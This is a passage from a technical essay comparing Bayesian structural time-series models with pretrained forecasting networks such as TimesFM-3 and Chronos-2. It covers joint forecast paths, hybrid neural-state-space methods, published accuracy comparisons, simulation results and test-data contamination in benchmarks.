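The widest interval that TimesFM-3 supplies directly is the 80% interval between its outer quantiles, so any wider interval requires a guess about the tails. For example, a standard normal distribution has a 99% quantile of 2.33, while a Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same 10% and 90% quantiles, has a 99% quantile of 3.55. The two distributions differ by less than 0.08 at each of the other seven quantiles that TimesFM-3 supplies. A hospital that plans for the worst week in a hundred would therefore get very different answers from forecasts that look almost identical in TimesFM-3's output.

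Totals are a bigger problem, because separate monthly quantiles contain no information about how the months move together. The local level model with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\tau^2 = 0.1$ shows how much this matters, since its correct answer is known. Keep its twelve monthly forecast distributions and change only the dependence between them:

| Dependence between the months | 80% interval for the twelve-month total |
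|---|---|
| Independent | ± 6.2 |
| As in the local level model | ± 13.8 |
| All months high or low together | ± 21.2 |

The shortcut of adding up the twelve 90% quantiles gives the upper end of the last interval. Questions about the path have the same problem. The chance that at least one month exceeds its own 90% quantile is 10% if the months move in lockstep and 72% if they are independent. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that infinitely many joint distributions share the same monthly distributions but give different probabilities for events that depend on the path.

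The simulated paths of a structural model already contain the dependence, but if the level moves more than the model allows, the interval for the total will be wrong too.

Users of a quantile model can add the dependence afterward with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. The usual version works like this:

1. Estimate a correlation $\rho$ between successive values from the history.
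2. Draw twelve standard normal numbers in which those for months $h$ and $k$ have correlation $\rho^{|h-k|}$.
3. Convert each number to a probability with the normal distribution function.
4. Take each month's forecast quantile at that probability, interpolating between the nine values and assuming some shape for the tails.

This needs one pass of the network, whereas feeding draws back in needs one for every step of every path (*Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, 2025). Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, tested such copulas on TimesFM-3, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2. They kept each month's simulated values and changed only how these were combined into paths. Over 14 tasks, compared with independent draws, a score for dependence over time improved by about 22% and a score for the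 whole path distribution by less than 3%. A fixed high correlation accounted for much of the improvement, and estimating $\rho$ brought no clear gain.

The copula's correlation pattern is rough. No single value of $\rho$ reproduces the forecast correlations in the local level example, which are 0.26 between months 1 and 2, 0.57 between months 11 and 12, and still 0.20 between months 1 and 12.

Generative models produce paths directly. PathFM, by Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), starts with a random number for each future step and gradually moves the whole set toward a plausible future. In training, the network learns which direction to move at each point along a straight line from random noise to the future that occurred. Generating a path ordinarily takes tens of network evaluations. A second round of training cuts that to one or two, after which the smaller version, with 126 million parameters,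 generates 32 paths in about 52 milliseconds on an NVIDIA L4 graphics processor.

In Yao and colleagues' own test of path quality, the larger version ranked first, but its lead over TimesFM-3 with a copula was not statistically significant. Thirty-two paths also give imprecise probability estimates for rare events. If the draws were independent, an estimated probability of 5% would have a standard error of almost 4 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for 4,000 paths from a structural model.

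### What each needs and offers

| | Bayesian structural model | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|
| History | Two full cycles to separate trend and season, or strong priors | Accepts 24 months or less |
| Number of series | One is enough | One is enough, after pretraining on over a trillion time points |
| Covariates | Coefficients with priors and intervals | Past and known future values, with no coefficients |
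| Stated prior knowledge | Priors and choice of components | No direct way to enter it |
| Readable components | Trend, season, regression | None |
| Forecast | Joint paths | Nine quantiles per step |
| Time per series | Seconds to minutes with MCMC | 25 milliseconds on a graphics processor |
| Licence | Open-source libraries that allow commercial use | Weights for non-commercial use only |

A structural model and TimesFM-3 can both forecast from a single short series. With only one year of monthly readings, the structural model relies on priors that the analyst wrote down to separate trend from season, while TimesFM-3 relies on patterns learned from its training data. Nobody can list which of those patterns a given forecast used.

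Covariates show the same difference. In Jain and Sen's example, a chain of ice cream shops enters its schedule of promotions, and the forecast rises by about 20% on the planned days because sales rose on past promotion days. If the chain has never run a promotion, its history contains no evidence of their effect. A structural model could use a prior centered on 20% with a wide spread, based on a manager's experience elsewhere. Even simple calendar knowledge can be hard to convey to the network. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year as sine and cosine covariates, its average error rose in seven of eight seasonal scenarios.

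Both types can handle missing values. The Kalman filter skips them, while pretrained networks such as t0 take a second input that marks them and have to learn from examples how much a gap should matter.

The difference in computing time is large for anyone with many series. Ebrahim and colleagues measured 24.9 milliseconds per series for TimesFM-3 on a consumer graphics card and 47.1 on an ordinary processor. At the first speed, 100,000 series take about 42 minutes. The statsmodels inflation example took 238 seconds to sample, and at that rate 100,000 series would take about nine months on one machine, although fully compiled code or maximum likelihood would be much faster. However, unlike the Kalman filter, the network has to reprocess the whole history for each new observation.

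A model's licence can rule it out before any of these differences matter. The TimesFM 3.0 weights have a non-commercial licence, according to Google Research's release page, *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*. A retailer that wants to run a pretrained model itself can use TimesFM-2.5 or Chronos-2, whose weights have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but TimesFM-2.5 accepts only the history of a single series as input.

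### A network that sets the variances

Several methods combine the two approaches. In *Deep State Space Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Rangapuram, Seeger and colleagues (2018) keep the linear Gaussian state-space model and let a recurrent network choose its parameters. For series $i$ at time $t$,

$$\theta_{i,t} = \Psi(x_{i,1},\dots,x_{i,t};\,W),$$

where $\theta_{i,t}$ contains the variances and other parameters, $x$ the covariates and $W$ the network's weights, which all series share. Training maximizes the sum of the marginal log likelihoods,

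$$\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid \theta_{i,1},\dots,\theta_{i,n_i}).$$

The Kalman filter computes each term, and automatic differentiation through the filter gives the gradient with respect to the network's weights. To forecast, the program runs the network once over the past and future covariates, filters the observations up to the present, and simulates future paths in the usual way.

The observations never enter the network. They affect the result only through the filter, which allows for noise and skips missing values. DeepAR, by contrast, takes every past observation as an input and has to run again for each sample path. The drawback of keeping observations out of the network is that two products with identical covariates get identical variances, however differently they sell. Rangapuram and colleagues therefore also gave the network an index that identifies each series in their tests on real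 data.

This resembles the hierarchical model for many products, but a function of price, category and calendar replaces the common average, so a new product has usable variances on its first day. In a test on simulated data with five groups of series, the network recovered the true parameters more accurately as the number of series per group rose from 20 to 140. The observation noise was among the hardest parameters to recover, as it also is in a single short series.

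Training produces one set of weights, and the forecast treats the resulting variances as known, so the method isn't Bayesian about its parameters. The exact filter also requires normal noise, and *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) notes that it is unclear how to extend the method to arbitrary distributions.

### Exponential smoothing with a recurrent network

Slawek Smyl's hybrid, which won the M4 forecasting competition in 2018, divides the work differently. Each series has its own smoothing weights and starting seasonal factors. Exponential smoothing uses them to track a level $l_t$ and multiplicative seasonal factors $s_t$, and the program divides the data by both. What remains is roughly on the same scale for every series, so one recurrent network can learn from all of them. Its output $r_{t,h}$ describes how the series will depart from a flat level over the next $h$ steps:

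$$\hat y_{t+h} = l_t \times s_{t+h} \times r_{t,h}.$$

Gradient descent adjusts the smoothing weights and the network together. The smoothing part models what is specific to each series, and the network supplies the shape of the trend, which is hard to estimate from one short series. Because the smoothing part uses the plain recursion rather than the Kalman filter, the forecast intervals have to come from another method.

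### Neural terms inside a structural model

A smaller change is to leave the states alone and replace only the regression:

$$y_t = \mu_t + s_t + f_W(x_t) + \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $f_W$ is a small network. In the Victoria model, it could learn that a degree of warming adds little to electricity demand at 18 °C and a lot at 35 °C, which the straight-line effect could not represent. For given weights, the program subtracts $f_W(x_t)$ from the data and runs the ordinary Kalman filter, which still computes the exact distribution of the states. A framework built on JAX, such as dynestyx, can differentiate through the network and the filter together.

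The network's inputs must not include the date or anything else that rises steadily, because the network and the trend would then both fit the same movements. For a single temperature variable, a few line segments that bend at chosen temperatures would do nearly as well as a network and be easier to check. A network becomes worthwhile when several variables interact.

*Deep Factors for Forecasting* (2019) applies a similar idea to many series. A recurrent network generates a few patterns shared by all the series, and each series has its own weights on those patterns. A classical model with random shocks describes the variation that the patterns don't explain.

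Neural networks can also replace the state-space equations, as in *Learning Interpretable Deep State Space Model for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2021). The likelihood can then no longer be computed exactly, so the program has to approximate the distribution of the states. The states also no longer correspond to a level or a season unless the model is designed so that they do.

### Pretraining on simulated trends and seasons

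Today the two are most often combined in the training data, where neural forecasters learn partly from series simulated with statistical models. According to *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026), the TimesFM corpus included artificial series from ARMA processes (ARIMA without differencing) and from sums of trends and seasonal patterns. TimesFM-3 also uses synthetic series, although Google hasn't described them in detail. In *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks*, Saha and Shmakov (2026) take 10% of their training series from a generator based on Gaussian processes, which draws random curves with a chosen correlation over time. They also build groups of series in which one affects another with a delay, a seasonal pattern or a sudden shock. These simulations supply relationships that are rare in public data,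 including known effects of covariates.

A network trained on simulated data can approximate a Bayesian forecast. Suppose a program draws parameters from a prior $p(\theta)$, simulates a history $y$ and a future value $\tilde y$ from a structural model, and trains a network to minimize the average pinball loss for $\tilde y$ given $y$. For every history, the best possible output is the corresponding quantile of the posterior predictive distribution. With enough simulations and a flexible enough network, the forecast would have the same quantiles as one from MCMC but require only one pass through the network. Analysts use the same simulator to check a prior.

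Real foundation models only resemble this ideal. Their training data mix simulations with web traffic, retail sales and much else, so the implied prior depends on that mixture, and a user can't change it without further training. A company with thousands of similar series could instead train its own small network on simulations from a structural model it trusts. It would keep its stated assumptions and gain speed, but would have to check the network against MCMC on some of the series.

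### The other "state-space models"

Since about 2021, machine learning researchers have also used "state-space model" for a type of neural network layer. The best-known example is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023 as an alternative to the transformer. Such a layer computes

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad o_t = C_t h_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the input, $o_t$ the output and $h_t$ a vector called the state. The equations look like those of a structural model, and both descend from control engineering, but they have no random shocks. Given the inputs, $h_t$ is a single known vector. It has no variance, and its entries have no meaning such as level or slope.

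Mamba's layer is closer to the output of a Kalman filter than to the model behind it. With a constant gain $K$, the filter for the local level model is exponential smoothing, which has the same form as the layer, with $A = 1-K$ and $B = K$. However, $K$ is determined by the two variances in the model, whereas Mamba's coefficients are trained to improve its predictions, and some of them change with the input.

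A forecaster built from Mamba layers can still give quantiles, but they come from its last layer, as in TimesFM-3, rather than from a distribution over the state. The term "state space model" can refer to models with or without such a distribution. *Deep Learning-based Approaches for State Space Models* (2024), for example, covers models in which neural networks set the parameters of a linear Gaussian system, whose state does have a distribution. The quickest way to tell which kind a model is is to check whether its state equation contains a noise term.

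## What the accuracy comparisons show

Two studies from 2025 compared a Bayesian structural model directly with other forecasting methods. The model ranked first in one study and in the middle in the other. The larger 2026 comparisons described here do not include such a model, but some compare pretrained networks with ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which are closely related to structural models.

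### Climate policy uncertainty

In *Probabilistic Forecasting of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, Besher, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) forecast three monthly indices that measure uncertainty about climate policy from newspaper articles, two for the United States and one for the world. They fitted a structural model in bsts with 60 economic and financial predictors, with and without Google search data. Seven competing models, none of them pretrained, received the same predictors: ARIMA, a long-memory variant called ARFIMA, a small autoregressive neural network and four deep learning models.

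The table gives the mean absolute error for the main US index, with search data included.

| Months ahead | Structural model | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.6 | 5.3 (ARFIMA) |
| 6 | 15.6 | 20.2 (autoregressive network) |
| 12 | 29.4 | 36.0 (autoregressive network) |
| 24 | 44.7 | 59.3 (autoregressive network) |

On the other two indices, the structural model was again the most accurate at 24 months, but ARIMA or the small network matched or beat it at some shorter horizons. Across all twelve combinations of index and horizon, the structural model with search data had an average rank of 2.5 among 16 entries. The version without search data came second with 3.1, and ARIMA third with 5.4.

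The study's twelve tests cover little more than one two-year episode, so they provide less evidence than twelve independent tests would. All of them end in June 2023, the 24-month test period contains the three shorter ones, and the three indices respond to many of the same events.

The errors may also be too low, for two reasons. First, Besher and colleagues chose the set of components with the lowest root-mean-square error for each index and horizon. If those errors came from the test months, the structural model had an unfair advantage. One of the chosen sets contains both a local level and a local linear trend, so it has two random-walk levels that can't be estimated separately from the data. Second, if the test used the recorded values of the predictors during the forecast period, a forecaster in June 2021 could not have matched the 24-month results with any of the models.

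All five error measures in the study apply only to point forecasts, so the ranking doesn't show whether the structural model's intervals were better than its competitors'.

The comparison of fixed and time-varying coefficients is probably the most useful result for someone building such a model. When every coefficient followed a random walk, the error for the main US index rose from 10.6 to 59.9 at three months and from 44.7 to 79.9 at 24 months. Letting the coefficients vary reduced the error in only two of the twelve cases. For models with dozens of predictors and a few hundred months of data, this supports Scott and Varian's advice to let only a few coefficients vary.

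### Contraceptive demand

The second study, *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (Hewage, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, 2025), compared 20 methods, including pretrained models, on 1,360 monthly series from Côte d'Ivoire. Each series records how many units of one product a health site distributed between January 2016 and December 2019. The forecasts ran one to three months ahead from three origins.

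The structural model had a local linear trend, twelve seasonal effects and a regression. One version used recent demand, dates and site details as predictors, and the other used population and family planning figures. TimeGPT, Chronos and Lag-Llama are pretrained networks from 2023 and 2024. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Method | MASE | CRPS | Minutes per forecast origin |
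|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.743 | 10.0 | 313 |
| TimeGPT with predictors | 1.258 | 15.6 | 0.5 |
| Chronos | 1.305 | 15.0 | 30 |
| Structural model, recent demand and site details | 1.327 | 15.3 | 47 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.379 | 15.4 | 30 |
| ARIMA | 1.386 | 15.7 | 27 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.483 | 15.8 | 39 |
| Structural model, population figures | 1.521 | 17.1 | 56 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.603 | 17.5 | 18 |

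The better structural model ranked 10th of 20 on MASE and, on CRPS, 8th of the 18 methods that produced distributions. Its accuracy was close to that of the pretrained models. Chronos had about 2% lower errors on both measures, while the structural model beat Lag-Llama on both and TimeGPT on CRPS. The running times come from different machines, but the structural model's 47 minutes is about two seconds per series, so MCMC was fast enough to be practical here.

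The random forest was much more accurate than these methods, with a CRPS 35% lower than the structural model's. Hewage and colleagues trained the random forest on all the series at once, so it could use the site and product codes to learn from similar sites. Those codes are useless to a model of one series, because they never change within it. A hierarchical structural model could also have shared information between sites, but the study doesn't include one.

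The structural model also suited these data poorly. It had to estimate an evolving trend and an evolving seasonal pattern from less than four years of data, and it assumed normal noise although demand at many sites is intermittent. The comparison fairly tests a standard specification applied to every series, which is how many companies would use it. A version with a count distribution and a fixed seasonal pattern might have done better.

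### 7,200 simulated series

In September 2026, Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3 on series they generated themselves, so no training data could have contained them. They fixed the design before producing any forecasts. They generated 200 series for each combination of nine processes and four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), or 7,200 in total, each with a further 12 steps to forecast.

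The main comparison methods were automatic ARIMA and automatic exponential smoothing, which choose a model form for each series. The others were Theta (which combines a trend line with exponential smoothing), the average of these three methods, and the seasonal naive rule. All five methods received the length of the seasonal cycle, while TimesFM-3 received only the values. The table gives the average MASE of TimesFM-3 and automatic ARIMA for the shortest and longest series.

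| Process | TimesFM-3, 24 obs. | ARIMA, 24 obs. | TimesFM-3, 200 obs. | ARIMA, 200 obs. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| Autoregression with moving average | 1.68 | 1.71 | 1.38 | 1.37 |
| ARIMA with drift | 4.66 | 5.28 | 4.30 | 4.20 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 1.32 | 2.28 | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Exponential smoothing with trend and season | 1.15 | 1.57 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Local level with a break | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
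| Growth that levels off | 1.14 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Intermittent demand | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Autoregression with changing variance | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.20 | 1.19 |

TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and automatic ARIMA in 10. In a direct test between the two, TimesFM-3 was significantly better in 11 combinations and significantly worse in 9. The test found no significant difference in the other 16, but it would probably have missed differences smaller than about 6%.

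TimesFM-3's main advantage was that it never failed badly. Ebrahim and colleagues divided each method's average error by that of the best method for the same process and length. The worst ratio was 1.31 for TimesFM-3, 2.22 for automatic ARIMA, 3.50 for automatic exponential smoothing and 4.69 for Theta. Other pretrained models did about as badly as ARIMA or worse, with worst ratios of 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex and 2.75 for Chronos-2. A company that can't use TimesFM-3 because of its licence would therefore have been no better protected from bad failures with TimesFM-2.5 or Chronos-2 than with ARIMA.

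#### Seasonal data

When the series had at least four yearly cycles, ARIMA's error was 21–24% lower than TimesFM-3's on the seasonal ARIMA series and 4–12% lower on the exponential smoothing series. On the seasonal ARIMA series, TimesFM-3 was less accurate than even the seasonal naive rule at every series length.

The automatic methods failed when the series covered only two cycles. On series generated by an exponential smoothing process, automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive rule and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. The program had the right family of models and the right cycle length, but by its selection criterion 24 observations were too few to justify seasonal terms, so it chose a nonseasonal form for all 200 series. Automatic ARIMA did the same on both seasonal processes. Ebrahim and colleagues reproduced these failures with a second implementation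 in R.

Without the two-cycle cases, ARIMA's worst ratio falls from 2.22 to 1.62. The comparison also depends on giving the seasonal naive rule the correct cycle length. In a further experiment with randomly drawn parameters, the classical methods had to test for seasonality first, which they could not do with only two cycles of data. The worst ratios were then almost equal, at 1.58 for ARIMA and 1.55 for TimesFM-3. ARIMA's ratio fell because the naive rule had become less accurate, not because ARIMA's forecasts for the two-cycle series had improved.

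#### A local level that jumps

One process in the simulation is itself a structural model, a local level model with a single sudden jump of 20 units. The standard deviation is 2 for the observation noise and 0.5 for the ordinary level shocks. The jump comes 70% of the way through the history, so every method has some data from the new level.

The point forecasts were similarly accurate. TimesFM-3 was about 5% more accurate than the best classical method with 48 and 96 observations, and exponential smoothing was slightly more accurate with 24 and 200. The classical methods' 80% intervals contained 97% to nearly 100% of the outcomes, while TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained 83% to 89% and were about half as wide.

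A structural model with normal shocks would probably have had the same problem, as in the earlier example of a jump without a break term. With 96 observations, the jump would raise the model's level variance from 0.25 to about 4.5 and widen its 80% interval at 12 steps from ±3.6 to ±9.9. The simulation does not include the usual remedies, which are heavy-tailed level shocks and an explicit break term.

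#### Intermittent demand

TimesFM-3's apparent success on intermittent demand came from the use of MASE as the error measure. About 70% of the values are zero, so the median is at or near zero, and MASE is lowest for forecasts close to the median. A forecast of zero at every step had a lower MASE than TimesFM-3. A shop that used either forecast to order stock would keep running out.

Forecasts of the whole distribution that used the quantiles of past values had a slightly lower pinball loss than TimesFM-3 at every length. So did forecasts from iETS, a state-space model designed for intermittent demand. The simulated demand didn't depend on the previous period, which is the easiest case for rules based on past frequencies.

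### Forecasts further ahead

Ebrahim and colleagues then repeated the simulation with a forecast horizon of 48 steps, or four years of monthly data. The table gives each method's worst ratio, leaving out the process that levels off, and the coverage of its 80% intervals over all nine processes.

| Method | Worst ratio, steps 1–12 | Steps 13–24 | Steps 25–48 | Coverage, steps 1–12 | Steps 25–48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
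| TimesFM-3 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.80 | 78.8% | 76.0% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.42 | 1.59 | 1.77 | 78.1% | 70.7% |
| Chronos-2 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 3.33 | 78.7% | 76.1% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.11 | 1.60 | 1.41 | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 3.49 | 2.17 | 1.67 | 77.9% | 78.4% |

TimesFM-3 protected against bad failures for about the first two years of monthly steps. In the last two years, ARIMA had the smaller worst ratio, although TimesFM-3 was still typically slightly closer to the best method.

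The strangest result came from the process that levels off. In the longest series, growth had already stopped near 200 when the forecast began, but for unknown reasons all three pretrained models forecast a decline. By step 48, the average forecast had fallen to 128 for TimesFM-3, 98 for TimesFM-2.5 and 146 for Chronos-2. Their MASE was between 5.3 and 12.2, compared with 2.5 for ARIMA and 1.1 for the naive rule.

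A local level model would have forecast a flat line here, close to the truth. A semilocal linear trend might instead have forecast too much growth, because its slope returns to the long-run average and most of the record shows growth. But an analyst can see this assumption in the model and change it.

The coverage figures are consistent with an earlier study that Ebrahim and colleagues cite. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that the calibration error of five pretrained models grew with the length of the forecast on six public datasets. The simulation suggests that this problem isn't specific to neural networks, since ARIMA's coverage fell by about as much as TimesFM-3's or slightly more. Exponential smoothing kept its coverage.

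Averages over processes also hide large errors that cancel out. In the 12-step test, TimesFM-3's average coverage was between 80% and 83% at every length, but it ranged from 58% to 92% across individual combinations of process and length. An analyst should therefore check coverage on the company's own series, whichever model produces the intervals.

### Two tests on real data

Ebrahim and colleagues also used 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition and its official 18-month test period. The competition's score averages two kinds of error relative to a seasonally adjusted naive rule, which scores 1.

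| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best competition entry on this sample (FFORMA, a weighted average of methods) | 0.831 |
| Smyl's hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network | 0.848 |
| TiRex | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 0.868 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 0.900 |

Four entries from 2018 beat every pretrained model. A plain average of three classical methods came within 1% of TimesFM-3. These series are longer than usual, with a median history of 281 months, which helps methods that estimate everything from one series.

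When Ebrahim and colleagues cut each history to its last 24 months, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.05, the classical methods averaged 1.10 and automatic ARIMA had 1.18. ARIMA's error was 12% higher than TimesFM-3's on these real series with two cycles, compared with 73% higher on the simulated seasonal ARIMA series. ARIMA still does worse, but by much less, when the seasonal pattern doesn't dominate the data. With 48 months, the classical average was level with the pretrained models again.

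The other test used 101 monthly series about the US economy. Each method forecast January 2025 to June 2026 from the preceding 20 years of data. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE at 0.540, followed by TiRex and the classical average at 0.556, while TimesFM-3 had 0.607. TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate than the seasonal naive rule but did not differ significantly from the other classical methods. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average error considerably. For example, after the cuts in short-term interest rates in 2024, it forecast that rates would keep falling much further than they did.

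The test is only weak evidence that the two sides are equally accurate. It used one forecast origin, and many of the 101 series move together because they describe the same economy, so it had little power to find a difference. It does give some evidence against a large advantage for either side on data of this kind.

### From ARIMA to structural models

Ebrahim and colleagues fitted no Bayesian structural model, so their results carry over to one only where it behaves like the models they did fit. A local level model without seasonality closely matches exponential smoothing. With a trend and seasonality, the two methods still work in nearly the same way, since both update a level, a slope and seasonal effects after each observation. A well-specified structural model should therefore do about as well as exponential smoothing or ARIMA on long series generated by a process with these components.

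ARIMA's lead of 21–24% is less likely to carry over. In the seasonal ARIMA process, successive yearly changes have a correlation of about 0.5, so if this January is higher than the last one, next January tends to be higher still. In a structural model with a local level, an evolving season and noise, that correlation is zero or negative. Adding a changing slope can make it positive, but then changes in all the months move together, unlike in the simulated data. A standard structural model would therefore be wrong for this process, and nobody has measured how much accuracy it would lose.

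The failure on two-cycle records might not carry over to structural models either, which would favor them. Automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing failed because the programs dropped the seasonal component. An analyst who builds a structural model includes that component by hand, so it stays in the model however short the record, and a prior can keep the twelve seasonal effects from fitting noise. This hypothesis is plausible but untested. With so short a record, the forecast could also depend heavily on the prior.

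Another experiment by Ebrahim and colleagues supports the idea that knowing the structure helps. They gave an ARIMA model the true form of each process, so it had to estimate only the parameters. It beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 cases, including short series where automatic ARIMA had lost. For the three nonseasonal ARIMA processes with 24 observations, automatic ARIMA was 10–14% less accurate than the model given the true form. In practice, an analyst never knows the true form, and a wrong guess can be worse than an automatic choice.

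The Bayesian part of the model could matter most for the intervals. With 24 observations, the classical intervals were too narrow on average. Averaging over the uncertain variances would have widened them, but the simulation can't show whether they would then have been the right width.

Even for the methods the study tested, the simulation is a poor guide to any particular real series. Ebrahim and colleagues matched each M4 series with the ten simulated series most like it in trend, seasonality and predictability, then used the results on those ten to predict whether TimesFM-3 or ARIMA would do better on the real one. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.06, so the predictions were no better than guessing. Their code and random seeds are public, so adding a structural model to the simulation would be easy.

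### Public benchmarks

Google reports that TimesFM-3 ranks first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks. GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, two widely used collections of test series from many fields, include automatic ARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing and the seasonal naive rule as baselines. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading pretrained models on GIFT-Eval also rank ahead of neural networks trained on each dataset separately. A high rank shows that a model works well across many datasets without tuning, but not how it compares with a structural model that an analyst has adapted to one series.

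Obermeier and colleagues built their own benchmark from 54 energy datasets, mostly with 15-minute readings, and forecast one to three days ahead. They scored each forecast by its root-mean-square error divided by the average size of the values.

| Model | Median error |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2, with weather and calendar data | 0.472 |
| TiRex-2, with weather and calendar data | 0.474 |
| XGBoost | 0.611 |
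| Random forest | 0.696 |

XGBoost, like the random forest, combines many decision trees. Obermeier and colleagues trained both on the full history of each series and tuned them for each one, yet Chronos-2 was significantly better without any training on the task. The weather data were forecasts available at the time, so in this respect the test is more realistic than the Victoria electricity example. Surprisingly, adding weather and calendar data did not significantly improve Chronos-2.

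The benchmark includes no ARIMA, exponential smoothing or structural model. Its test period is only about 47 days per dataset at 15-minute resolution, so it doesn't cover a full year. Results can also differ for individual uses. Obermeier and colleagues cite a study of electricity prices in five European markets in which models trained for the task beat every pretrained model, although the pretrained ones had no covariates.

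### When the test data are in the training data

A pretrained model may have an advantage on a public benchmark because its training data included the test series. In a 2025 study that Ebrahim and colleagues cite, Marcel Meyer, Sascha Kaltenpoth and two co-authors examined 401 datasets that researchers had used to test 22 pretrained models. Only about 24 of the datasets (6%) were absent from all the models' training data. An overlap of 0.1% could change the mean absolute percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

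Training data can overlap with test data in several ways. Amazon trained the original Chronos on the M4 monthly series but held back the final 18 months, which were the test values. Google's documented training data for TimesFM-3 exclude the GIFT-Eval test datasets, which include M4, but Google hasn't fully described the artificial series in the training data. A network can also learn about a test period from related series. A network trained on hotel searches from spring 2020, for example, has information about the collapse in air travel even without any airline series.

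The simulation avoids this problem completely for individual series, although TimesFM-3 may have learned from artificial series of the same types. The US economic data nearly avoid it, because the forecasts start in 2025, more than a year after the latest date in Google's description of the training data. But TimesFM-3 came out two months after the test period ended, so the result depends on that description being complete.

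A structural model fitted to one series can't contain test values from pretraining, but the analyst can still let them influence the model. This happened through the search queries for the unemployment model and possibly through the choice of components for the climate policy indices. The safest test for both structural and pretrained models is to store forecasts now and score them when the data arrive.

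The 2026 survey of probabilistic forecasting by Besher and colleagues describes Bayesian structural models, but none of the 17 models in its experiment is one, so it offers no direct comparison. On the last twelve months of the airline passenger series, TimesFM-2.5 had the best CRPS, and its intervals contained 11 of the 12 values. This result comes from a single forecast of one of the best-known series in statistics, which the training data could easily have included. pybuc's example forecasts the same twelve months with a Bayesian structural model, so adding one to the experiment would have taken little work.
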